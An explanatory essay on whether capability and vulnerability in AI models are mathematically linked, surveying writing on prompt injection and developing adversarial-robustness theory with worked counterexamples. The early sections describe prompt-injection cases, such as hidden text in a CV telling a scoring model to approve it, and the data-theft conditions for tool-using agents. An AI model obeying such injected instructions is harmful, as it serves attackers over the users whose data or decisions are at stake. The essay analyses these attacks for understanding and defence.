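# Capability and vulnerability in AI models: whether a mathematical link can be proved

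## What is claimed when capability and vulnerability are called the same thing?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to data during training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such models often do well on ordinary inputs but badly on inputs designed to make them fail. An image classifier can mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. A language model, which continues a text one token (word fragment) at a time, can follow an instruction that a stranger hid in a web page. Capability means how well a model does a specified task on ordinary inputs, and vulnerability means how often, or how easily, a specified attacker can make that model fail. Several writers on security argue that the two are fundamentally the same thing, and some state this as if it were a law.

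The claim is strongest for language models. A language model is useful because its output depends on the text a user gives it, such as a request, a contract or some code. That same dependence lets an attacker steer the output by supplying text. Removing it would prevent such attacks but would also make the model useless.

### Who makes the claim, and how literally

In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), Bruce Schneier argues that language models mix data and commands, as pay phones did in the 1960s. AT&T sent voices and switching commands down the same line, so a caller could phone for free by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into the handset. AT&T changed the tones, made them more complex and tried to keep them secret, but the general problem lasted until a 1980s standard, Signaling System 7, moved the commands to a separate channel. Schneier thinks that nobody can yet separate data from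 commands in language models, because the power of data to change what the model does is "a feature, not a bug". The same feature, he writes, enables prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in material that an application gives it to process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written by David C and published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview.

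Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", puts the claim most plainly. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he says that language models are useful because they follow instructions in content, and that they do so whoever wrote the content. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user persuades the model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. His "trifecta" is the three conditions that together let an attacker steal data from an agent (a model that can use tools): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft without changing the model or its abilities. A good part of what people call a model's vulnerability is therefore a property of the system around it.

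Barath Raghavan and Schneier go further in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025). The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is an account of decision-making that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots. An agent that reads the web has adversaries inside its loop, because they can write the data it observes. Raghavan and Schneier write that the advantage of web-scale information is "identical to the attack surface", and they call the ability to follow natural-language instructions "inseparable" from the model's vulnerability. But they also offer a trilemma, "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two", which is hard to reconcile with the word "identical". By their own account, a system can be smart and secure if it checks everything slowly, which means that capability and vulnerability can be separated. Three months later, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*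 (2026), they kept the trilemma but were more careful about the cause. They say scientists do not know how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way developers train them, and they count overconfidence and obsequiousness among the training choices.

A 2026 post about the "helpful AI" paradox on the engineering blog tianpan.co opens by calling the useful property and the exploitable property "identical". It ends by calling their relation a trade-off, arguing that every defence against malicious instructions also blocks some legitimate ones. These claims differ, since a trade-off requires two quantities that can vary separately, and the post proves neither.

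*Declarations, Rank, and Drift* (2026), a submission to the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the claim most literally. It calls capability and vulnerability "two names for one and the same operation", in which context moves the boundary of a word. A model that should refuse dangerous requests has to apply some boundary for "dangerous". The phrase "as homework" can shift that boundary, and so can the examples and instructions that make the model useful. According to the paper, nobody can block only the bad shifts, because telling them from legitimate ones requires another boundary judgement, which context can also shift. LessWrong's moderators rejected the submission for reasons that included insufficient quality and difficulty of evaluation, but the rejection does not refute the argument. For a mathematical claim, it matters more that the paper takes much of its vocabulary from theorems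 about tensors, presents those theorems only as a motivating analogy, and concedes that nothing shows they carry over.

All this shows only that people make the claim. None of these writers derives one quantity from the other or measures both on the same set of models.

### An identity, a trade-off or a correlation

Let $C$ be a measure of a model's capability, such as its accuracy on a benchmark, and let $V$ be a measure of its vulnerability, such as the share of attacks that succeed. "Capability is vulnerability" could mean at least three things, which would require quite different proofs.

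Read as an identity, the claim is that $V = g(C)$ for every model in a stated class, with the same function $g$ throughout. Anyone who knew a model's benchmark score could then calculate how often attacks on it succeed. If $g$ always rises with $C$, no developer could lower $V$ without lowering $C$. Two models with equal capability and unequal vulnerability would refute this identity. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports unequal vulnerability after a change in the safety-training data. Mean vulnerability was 0.25 in one version of the main training recipe and 0.49 in the other, and two other recipes showed gaps in the same direction (0.364 against 0.523, and 0.382 against 0.521). The preregistered prediction was in the opposite direction. A counterexample would also have to show that the models being compared are equally capable.

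A trade-off is a proved limit, usually an inequality, that prevents two quantities from both reaching their best values. Suppose somebody proved that $V \ge C - 0.6$ for every model in some class, where $C$ is the model's accuracy and $V$ is the attacker's success rate, both between 0 and 1. At an accuracy of 0.9, attacks would then succeed at least 30% of the time, whatever the developer did. But the inequality also permits a model with the same accuracy on which attacks succeed 80% of the time, and it would allow the developer to lower that rate to 30% without losing any accuracy. The constant matters too. The inequality $V \ge C - 1$ holds for every model, because $C - 1$ is never above zero, so it rules nothing out. Mathematicians call such a bound vacuous.

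A correlation is a still weaker claim, and a different kind of claim. It means that higher $C$ tends to go with higher $V$ among the models measured, which may reflect only how companies trained their models in those years. A correlation can even have the opposite sign from a trade-off that holds for the same models. If every existing model is far from the proved limit, better training can raise $C$ and lower $V$ at once, so capable models will look safer than weak ones until the limit starts to constrain them. For language models, even the evidence for a correlation is mixed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) covers models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In some tests, those steps exposed the harmful intention behind a disguised request, and the reasoning models refused more reliably than models without such steps.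 Other evaluations found reasoning models vulnerable in particular languages or on particular topics, and the survey does not conclude that reasoning ability makes a model safer.

The informal arguments mostly establish that capability and vulnerability share a cause. In Schneier's example of the telephone network, one design, which carried voice and commands on a single line, enabled both paid and stolen calls. Suppose an exchange carried 10,000 paid calls and 50 stolen ones in a day. AT&T changes its tones, and the next day there are still 10,000 paid calls but only 5 stolen ones. Then the new tones get passed around, and the stolen calls rise to 500. The number of stolen calls changed while the number of paid calls and the shared cause stayed the same. One mechanism may well make a language model both useful and exploitable, but no equation between $C$ and $V$ follows from that.

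A weaker claim might follow. The telephone company was eventually able to separate data from commands, but Schneier doubts that anyone can currently do the same for a language model. If he is right, and if mixing the two always leaves an opening, then no useful language model has a vulnerability of exactly zero. This is a trade-off claim, and it doesn't specify whether one attack in two must succeed or one in a billion. David C takes roughly this position. Programmers can stop SQL injection, the corresponding attack on databases, with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from running a visitor's text as a command. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have such a fix, because a language model only predicts the next token and draws no inherent line between data and instruction. He still expects designers to reduce the likelihood of attacks and the damage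 they do, which would be impossible at fixed capability if an equation determined vulnerability from capability.

### Models, attackers and errors

A trained model is a mathematical function, $f_\theta$, that takes an input $x$ and returns an output, so it is possible to prove things about it. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a classifier of handwritten digits, $x$ might be the 784 brightness values of a 28-by-28 image, and the output would be one of the ten digits. For a language model, $x$ is a sequence of tokens, and the output is a probability for each possible next token.

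A model's architecture specifies the steps of the calculation but not the values of the parameters. The model class, $\mathcal{F} = \{f_\theta\}$, is the set of all functions that the architecture can compute as the parameters vary, and training picks one of them. Expressiveness is how rich this class is, measured for instance by the number of parameters or by the range of functions that its members can approximate. It is easily confused with capability, which is a property of a single model rather than of a class. For example, a very large digit classifier with random parameters comes from a highly expressive class but gets only about one digit in ten right.

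Vulnerability depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered within those limits so that the model gets it wrong. In work on images, the attacker typically adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, subject to $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget and the double bars denote a norm, a way of measuring size. The choice of norm matters. If an attacker shifts each of 784 pixels by 0.1, the change has size 0.1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest single shift, but $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance. For prompt injection, the threat model might instead allow any 200 tokens inside one web page, written by somebody who cannot see the model's parameters. The idea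 of a small change hardly applies there.

With a threat model in place there are two error rates. The standard error is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{err}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[f(x) \ne y\right]$$

where $y$ is the right answer for $x$ and the probability runs over ordinary inputs. The robust error is the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation makes the model wrong:

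$$\mathrm{err}_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\text{there is a } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x+\delta) \ne y\right]$$

A spam filter small enough to check by hand shows how they behave. Its input is a single number, a suspicion score, and it flags every message whose score is above a threshold. Ten equally common messages arrive. The five honest ones score 1, 2, 3, 4.8 and 5.5, and the five spam messages score 5.3, 6.5, 7, 8 and 9. With the threshold at 5, the filter gets only the honest message at 5.5 wrong, so its standard error is 0.10. Now let an attacker move any score by up to 0.5 in either direction. The honest message at 4.8 can end up above the threshold and the spam at 5.3 can end up below it. Together with the message that was wrong from the start, that makes three in ten, a robust error of 0.30. A budget of 1.6 brings in the spam at 6.5 as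 well and raises the robust error to 0.40. Other thresholds give other members of the same model class:

| Threshold | Standard error | Robust error at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 5.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100 (flags nothing) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The filters with thresholds 5 and 5.9 are equally accurate but not equally robust, so even in this small class, robust error cannot be calculated from standard error alone. Robust error can never be lower than standard error, because leaving the input alone ($\delta = 0$) is always within the budget. The filter that flags nothing therefore does badly on both, although no attacker can change its decisions. It is the most vulnerable filter in the table if vulnerability means robust error, but not vulnerable at all if vulnerability means the gap between the two errors. The filter fits the saying that a model which ignores its input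 is safe and worthless only under the second meaning.

The Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity without reference to right and wrong answers. It applies to functions with numerical outputs, such as the score that a classifier computes before it decides, and it is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input:

$$L = \sup_{x \ne x'} \frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

(The symbol "sup" means the least upper bound, which here is the maximum.) Suppose the spam filter with threshold 5 computes $f(x) = 3(x - 5)$ and flags a message when the result is positive. Its Lipschitz constant is $L = 3$, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change the output by at most 1.5. The spam message at 7 has an output of 6, so it stays flagged, and the attacker would need a shift of at least $6/3 = 2$ to get it through. But $f(x) = 300(x - 5)$ makes the same decision on every message and has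 a Lipschitz constant of 300. The constant therefore indicates vulnerability only when combined with the margin, which is the distance between a model's output and the point at which its decision flips.

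## What must a statement specify before it can be proved?

The saying that capability is vulnerability names no models, no task and no attacker, so nobody can prove or refute it as it stands. Anyone who wants to turn it into a theorem has to fix six things:

- the model class $\mathcal{F}$, meaning the functions that the statement covers;
- the measure of capability, such as accuracy on a stated task, or else the measure of expressiveness, which is a different quantity;
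- the data distribution, meaning which inputs occur, how often, and with which right answers;
- the threat model, including the perturbation budget;
- the measure of vulnerability;
- the quantifier, meaning whether the statement is about every model in the class, at least one, most of them, or the one that training produces.

A problem with one-dimensional inputs is small enough to show how much depends on each choice.

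### Two models with equal accuracy

Let the inputs be numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The right label is 1 for inputs above 1/2 and 0 for the rest, and the attacker may move any input by up to $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Model A uses this same rule, so it is never wrong on ordinary inputs and its standard error is 0. The attacker can push an input across 1/2 only if it lies between 0.49 and 0.51, so the robust error is 2%.

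Model B gives the same answers as Model A except at the 50 points 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, ..., 0.99, where its answers are wrong. A random input has zero probability of being one of these points, so Model B also has a standard error of 0. But the points are 0.02 apart, so every input is within 0.01 of one on the same side of 1/2. The attacker can move any input to such a point, which makes the robust error 100%.

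This pair of models is a counterexample to the literal identity $V = g(C)$, because $g$ would have to return both 2% and 100% for the same accuracy.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) gives a formula for robust error that helps explain the difference. For each label, the formula takes the region where the model gives some other answer, widens it by $\varepsilon$ on every side, and counts the inputs with that label inside the widened region. Model A answers 0 up to 0.50, so widening extends that region to 0.51 and catches 1% of all inputs. Widening the region on the other side catches another 1%. In Model B, each of the 50 points widens into an interval 0.02 long, and together these intervals cover the whole range. Standard error depends only on the share of inputs the model gets wrong, while robust error also depends on how those inputs are spread out.

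The example does not depend on single points having probability zero. If each of Model B's 50 points is replaced with an interval $10^{-8}$ wide, centred on the same place, its standard error becomes $50 \times 10^{-8}$, or one mistake in two million inputs, and its robust error is still 100%. Moving Model A's threshold from 0.5 to 0.5000005 makes the accuracies exactly equal again, because Model A then also makes one mistake in two million. Its robust error is still 2%.

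Model B looks contrived, but the idea behind it appears in earlier research. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) suggested that the inputs that fool a network might be extremely improbable but lie near virtually every test case, as the rational numbers lie near every real number. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) described a classifier of this kind, which correctly labels every irrational number as positive or negative but mislabels every rational one. They then asked why a deep network would ever learn such a strange rule.

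Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, boundary tilting, needs only straight boundaries. Suppose the inputs are points in a plane, and all ordinary data lie at $(-1, 0)$ or $(1, 0)$, with the sign of the first coordinate as the label. The rules $x_1 > 0$ and $x_1 + 100x_2 > 0$ both classify every ordinary input correctly. An attacker needs a shift of size 1 to defeat the first rule but only about 0.01 to defeat the second, because the second rule's boundary is tilted so far that it passes very close to the data. They prove that tilting along a direction in which the data hardly vary can make a linear classifier arbitrarily vulnerable without affecting its performance. So two models can be equally accurate but differ greatly in vulnerability without either being pathological.

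The refutation does require a class that contains both models. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only single thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99, an exact equation holds on the uniform data:

$$\mathrm{err}_{0.01}(f) = \max\left(0.02,\ \mathrm{err}(f) + 0.01\right)$$

A threshold at 0.6, for instance, has a standard error of 10% and a robust error of 11%. But this equation contradicts the saying, since a more accurate threshold never has a higher robust error than a less accurate one. The equation also depends on how the data are spread. The spam filters with thresholds 5 and 5.9 were single thresholds too, but they had equal standard errors and different robust errors because the ten messages were not spread evenly.

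### Why expressiveness cannot equal one model's vulnerability

Some versions of the claim are about expressiveness, which is often measured by the VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination. Models that label a number 1 if it is above a threshold and 0 otherwise have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can label the lower of two numbers 1 and the higher one 0.

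Now allow each threshold up to 50 exceptional points, as in Model B. The VC dimension rises to 101. However somebody labels 101 inputs, at most 50 of them have the rarer label, so a model can put its threshold at one end of the range and treat those 50 as exceptions. (With 102 inputs this fails if the lower 51 have the label 1 and the upper 51 the label 0.)

Models A and B both belong to this larger class, which has an expressiveness of 101, but A's robust error is 2% and B's is 100%. Model A also belongs to the class of single thresholds, so the same robust error occurs at two values of expressiveness. Similarly, if an engineer replaces a network with a larger one that computes exactly the same function, the class becomes richer but the attacker's chances of success do not change.

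A theorem can still relate expressiveness to vulnerability if it measures vulnerability by a property of the whole class, such as the lowest robust error among members with zero standard error, or the average over members. On the uniform data, this lowest error is 2% in both classes, although their VC dimensions are 1 and 101.

### What counts as a successful attack

A third model answers 1 whatever the input. Like the spam filter that flags nothing, it is perfectly stable but useless, with a standard error of 50%. Whether it is less vulnerable than Model A depends on the definition of vulnerability.

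Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort existing definitions of a successful attack by what they compare with the model's answer on the altered input. Under "prediction change", an attack succeeds if that answer differs from the model's answer on the original input. Under "corrupted instance", it succeeds if the answer differs from the right label of the original input, which is the robust error defined earlier. Under "error region", it succeeds if the answer differs from the right label of the altered input.

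| Model | Standard error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers 1 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 51% |

The useless model is the safest of the three under prediction change, but not under the other two definitions. Model A is never wrong, so the error-region definition gives it a vulnerability of zero. The definitions other than error region give it 2%, because a small shift near 1/2 changes the right answer, and they count it as a failure when the model correctly changes its prediction.

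*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how far the definitions can diverge. The inputs are strings of bits in which the first two bits always agree, and the right answer is the first bit. One model reads the first bit and the other reads the second, so both are always right on ordinary inputs. The attacker may flip one bit. Under the error-region definition, the model that reads the first bit has a robust error of 0, and the other has 100% because a single flip can make the second bit differ from the first, which is still the right answer. Under the corrupted-instance definition, both have 100% because the attacker can flip whichever bit the model reads.

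This matters for any claim that improving accuracy reduces robustness. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out that under the usual robust error, even a model that reproduces the true label probabilities exactly is in general not the most robust one. They think this is one of the main reasons for the observed trade-off. Their alternative measure compares the model's output with the true probabilities at the altered input, so the true model is the best one. A dataset does not contain the true probabilities for altered inputs, so they work with bounds on their measure. The dispute may matter less for imperceptible changes to photographs. If a small change never alters the right label, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree, and the prediction-change definition also agrees with them for a model that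 is right on all ordinary inputs.

Other definitions make it harder for an attack to count as successful. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies a measure that tolerates wrong answers on a small share of the inputs within the budget. The short-interval version of Model B would look safe almost everywhere under this measure, because only about one in two million of the positions the attacker can reach gives a wrong answer. The standard formulas also need care. According to *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022), there is no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk, and some theorists have published incorrect proofs because they ignored whether the widened region has a well-defined size.

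The outcome can also depend on the budget. Suppose there are only two equally common inputs, 0 with the label 0 and 1 with the label 1. With a budget of 0.4, a threshold at 1/2 has no standard error and no robust error. With a budget of 1.1, the attacker can turn either input into the other, so any model that is right on both has a robust error of 100%. A model that always answers 1 has a robust error of 50%. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, prove that a budget only slightly too large for the data can make the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs. They conclude that the budget should vary from place to place with the distance between the classes.

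All these definitions also assume an attacker who finds a harmful perturbation whenever one exists. Diochnos and colleagues note that finding one may be computationally infeasible. Proving that such a perturbation exists therefore doesn't show how much computation an attack would take.

### Six kinds of statement

Once the measures are fixed, the quantifier determines what kind of evidence could support the statement.

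The broadest statements cover all functions, however they are computed, so their proofs can use only the data distribution and the threat model. On the uniform data, no function has a robust error below 2%. To see this, pair each input between 0.48 and 0.50 with the one 0.02 above it. The attacker can move both to their midpoint, where the function gives a single answer, which is wrong for one of them. So at least half of the inputs between 0.48 and 0.52 are open to attack. Diochnos and colleagues prove a much larger effect for inputs made of random bits. With 10,000 bits, any classifier that errs on 1% of inputs will err on half of them if the attacker may flip about 117 bits.

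A statement about all members of a class needs a proof that uses something the members share, and a single counterexample refutes it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes such a claim about language models whose architecture represents instructions and data in a shared way. It claims that alignment training can improve these models' average behaviour but cannot guarantee robustness in the worst case. The class can also consist of defences, as in *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), which covers every continuous "wrapper" defence that is placed around a model and preserves the model's usefulness.

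To prove that some model in a family is both accurate and robust, it is enough to construct one. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, do this for data in which examples of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. Their classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A perturbation of size up to $r$ cannot bring an input closer to a wrong class than to its own, so it never makes the classifier wrong. Therefore no theorem can show that accurate and robust functions are impossible on such data, but the construction does not show that training can find this classifier.

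A statement about a typical random member concerns most of the models obtained by drawing parameters at random. Proving it requires specifying the distribution of the parameters, and sampling can provide evidence for it. If a single threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, there is an 80% chance that its standard error on the uniform data exceeds 10%, and zero chance that the draw produces Model A. We may learn little about trained models from such a result, because the purpose of training is to find untypical members.

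A statement about what a training algorithm outputs has to specify the algorithm and the amount of data. A proof can support it, and so can many training runs with different random starting points. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns against inferring that a robust classifier can be learned from the fact that one exists. The pair of models that read one bit shows why. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the right answer is the first bit or the second. The two bits agree in every training example, so no amount of data reveals the result. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that any learning algorithm then has an expected robust error of at least 50% under the error-region definition, even though a model with zero robust error exists whichever way the coin lands.

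The narrowest statements are about one trained model, and the evidence for them is measurement. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that input, but a failed attack does not prove that the model is safe there. Verification software can sometimes prove that no perturbation within the budget makes the model fail on an input, and certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs with such a proof. Zhang and Sun (2024) explain in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that attacks tend to overestimate robustness and certificates tend to underestimate it, so the true value lies between them. Measurements of many models can show a correlation, but they cannot support a claim about every member of a class.

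A result about some network and a result about every network can both be true of the same problem. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) consider networks whose layer sizes are fixed in advance, on certain classification problems and with enough data for those sizes. With high probability, some network of those sizes classifies every training and validation example correctly, but every network of those sizes fails close to a number of these examples. There is also a network of a different size that is right on all of them and in a small region around each. The vulnerability in these problems therefore comes from fixing the sizes rather than from accuracy itself.

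### The form a proof would need

The trade-off version of the claim can be written as a template:

$$\text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}:\quad V(f) \ge g(C(f)), \quad \text{with } g \text{ increasing}$$

Here $g$ gives the lowest vulnerability that the theorem allows at each level of capability. It must rise with capability, though it may do so in steps. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) notes that robust error is never lower than standard error, so $V \ge 1 - C$ holds for every model if $V is robust error and $C$ is accuracy. But this lower bound falls as accuracy rises, so the inequality supports the opposite of the claim.

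An inequality can match the template on paper and still fail to establish a trade-off. Three tests help to tell.

One question is whether the two quantities are coupled, meaning that no model can reach the best value of both. Under the prediction-change definition, they are coupled for the uniform data. Any function with an accuracy above 51% must give each answer for some input between 0.01 and 0.99. That range therefore contains a point with both answers arbitrarily close to it. The attacker can change the answer for every input less than 0.01 from that point, so the vulnerability is at least 2%. A model that always answers 1 has a vulnerability of 0, and Model A has an accuracy of 100%, but no function achieves both.

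Under the corrupted-instance definition, the minimum vulnerability is also 2%, but it applies to useless functions as much as to accurate ones, and Model A reaches it with perfect accuracy. It therefore limits only robustness. Under the error-region definition, Model A has perfect accuracy and no vulnerability, so there is no limit. The models, data and attacker were the same in all three cases.

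A bound on the sum of capability and robustness does not prove a coupling between them if it follows from a separate limit on each. If capability can never exceed 10 and robustness can never exceed 20, their sum can never exceed 30, but one model may still score 10 and 20 at once. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) proves a sum bound of this kind for robot policies, so it does not establish a coupling.

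A coupled bound may still be vacuous, which can be checked by comparing it with what real models achieve. Tai describes the raw-pixel version of his bound as loose by about $10^3$ nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), so actual models are far from reaching it. Zhang and Sun, by contrast, calculate that no classifier can exceed a certified robust accuracy of 67.49% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The best published result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, less than five percentage points below that limit. Their limit therefore rules out results that researchers might otherwise have hoped for, but it does not by itself show that standard accuracy must suffer.

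Finally, the assumptions must be checkable on real models and data. Zhang and Sun had to estimate how far the classes overlap from a finite sample, so their 67.49% is only as accurate as that estimate. Diochnos and colleagues say that their theorem for random bits does not cover images or voices. Yang and colleagues measured their assumption on four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, every test image differed from every training image of another class by at least 0.22 in some pixel. Their theorem requires only 0.062, twice the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. In SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the separation held after they removed a few duplicate images and a few very noisy ones. They note that images outside the datasets might lie closer together, so the measurements do not guarantee a perfectly robust classifier for all photographs.

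## For which models is there an exact equation?

Several exact equations for vulnerability exist. To support the saying that capability is vulnerability, an equation would have to show vulnerability rising with some measure of capability. Most of the known equations either contain no such measure or don't show vulnerability rising with it. The simplest equation describes linear classifiers.

### Linear classifiers

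A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and decides by the sign of the total, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The right label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so the margin $y f(x)$ is positive when the classifier is right.

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,(w \cdot \delta)$. Suppose the attacker may shift every input number by up to $\varepsilon$, which is a budget in the maximum norm $\ell_\infty$. A shift in the $i$-th number can lower the margin by at most $\varepsilon |w_i|$. The attacker can achieve this for all the numbers at once by choosing the direction of each shift according to the sign of its weight. The worst perturbation therefore lowers the margin by exactly $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. For a general norm, the same reasoning gives

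$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta) = y f(x) - \varepsilon \|w\|_*, \qquad \|w\|_* = \max_{\|u\| \le 1} w \cdot u$$

Here $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights, the largest change in score that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. It is also the Lipschitz constant of $f$. The dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights for an $\ell_\infty$ budget and the ordinary length of $w$ for an $\ell_2$ budget.

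Suppose a classifier has 10,000 weights of 0.01 each, and an attacker can shift each input by up to 0.01 ($\varepsilon = 0.01$ in the maximum norm). Each shift changes the score by at most 0.0001, but together they can change it by 1. If the attacker chose the direction of each shift at random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically change by about 0.01, a hundredth of the worst case.

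The formula also gives the robust error exactly. If a score of zero counts as a mistake, then

$$\mathrm{err}_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr\left[\,y f(x) \le \varepsilon \|w\|_*\right]$$

The standard error is the probability that the margin is at or below zero. So the robust error depends on how large the margins are, while accuracy depends only on how many are positive. The classifier above has no standard error if every input has a margin of 2 or if every input has a margin of 0.5, but its robust error is zero in the first case and 100% in the second. The equation is exact for every linear classifier, but it does not link capability to vulnerability.

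The weights, like the spam filter's Lipschitz constant, measure vulnerability only when compared with the margin. The relevant quantity is the ratio $|f(x)| / \|w\|_*$, which is the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

The formula extends to some neural networks, but only locally. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Such a network divides its inputs into regions and is linear within each one. The formula is exact, with the local slope in place of $w$, as long as no allowed perturbation moves the input out of its region.

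### Robust error as a sum

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an equation that holds for every classifier:

$$\mathrm{err}_\varepsilon(f) = \mathrm{err}(f) + \mathrm{bdy}_\varepsilon(f)$$

The last term is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that are close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to cause a mistake. The equation holds because every input counted in the robust error is misclassified either without any perturbation or only after one, and no input is both.

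The spam filter with ten messages shows how little the equation restricts the two terms. The honest messages score 1, 2, 3, 4.8 and 5.5, and the spam messages score 5.3, 6.5, 7, 8 and 9. The attacker can move a score by 0.5.

| Threshold | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 5.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

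Raising the threshold from 2.4 to 4 lowers both terms. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowers the standard error but increases the boundary error by twice as much, so the more accurate filter is less robust. Raising it from 5 to 5.9 changes only the boundary error. The equation is true in every row, so lowering one term doesn't determine whether the other rises, falls or stays the same.

It is easy to rearrange the equation into something that looks like the claim. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model gets right under every allowed perturbation, so

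$$\text{boundary error} = \text{accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy}$$

If vulnerability is measured by boundary error, which is accuracy minus robust accuracy, each extra point of accuracy adds a point of vulnerability only when robust accuracy stays the same. A model with 90% accuracy and 60% robust accuracy has a boundary error of 30%. If training raises the two figures to 95% and 70%, the boundary error falls to 25%.

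On some data the terms conflict. Tsipras and colleagues constructed such a case, and Zhang and colleagues later added a simpler one. The inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the right label alternates between stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no standard error, but every input is within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a standard error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%. The terms conflict because the stripes are so narrow that the attacker can move any input into one with the other label. The decomposition also holds for wide stripes, where a classifier can have low standard error and low robust error.

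Researchers have mainly used the equation in training. The error counts are intractable to minimise, so Zhang and colleagues replaced each term with a smooth upper bound and trained networks on the sum. A tuning parameter sets the weight of the second term. Their method, TRADES, reached about 57% robust accuracy in a setting where the earlier defences in one survey had reached at most about 47%.

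### Errors in random noise

One equation does connect a kind of capability to a kind of vulnerability. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) measure performance on images with added Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They assume that the noise never changes the right label. Let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies of one image that the model gets wrong.

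For a linear classifier, the inputs it gets wrong around that image form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Let $d$ be the distance from the clean image to this boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. The model makes an error when this number exceeds $d$. If $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $t$, then $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, and therefore

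$$d = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For other models the equation becomes an inequality. By a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, whenever $\mu$ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. The theorem covers error regions of any shape, and a half-space reaches the limit exactly. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the limit is as follows:

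| Error rate in noise | Largest possible median distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.233 |
| 0.1% | 0.309 |
| 0.0001% | 0.475 |

A model that makes fewer errors on noisy inputs can have its nearest error farther from the clean input, so here higher capability goes with lower vulnerability, contrary to the saying. But cutting the error rate in noise from one in a hundred to one in a million only about doubles that distance.

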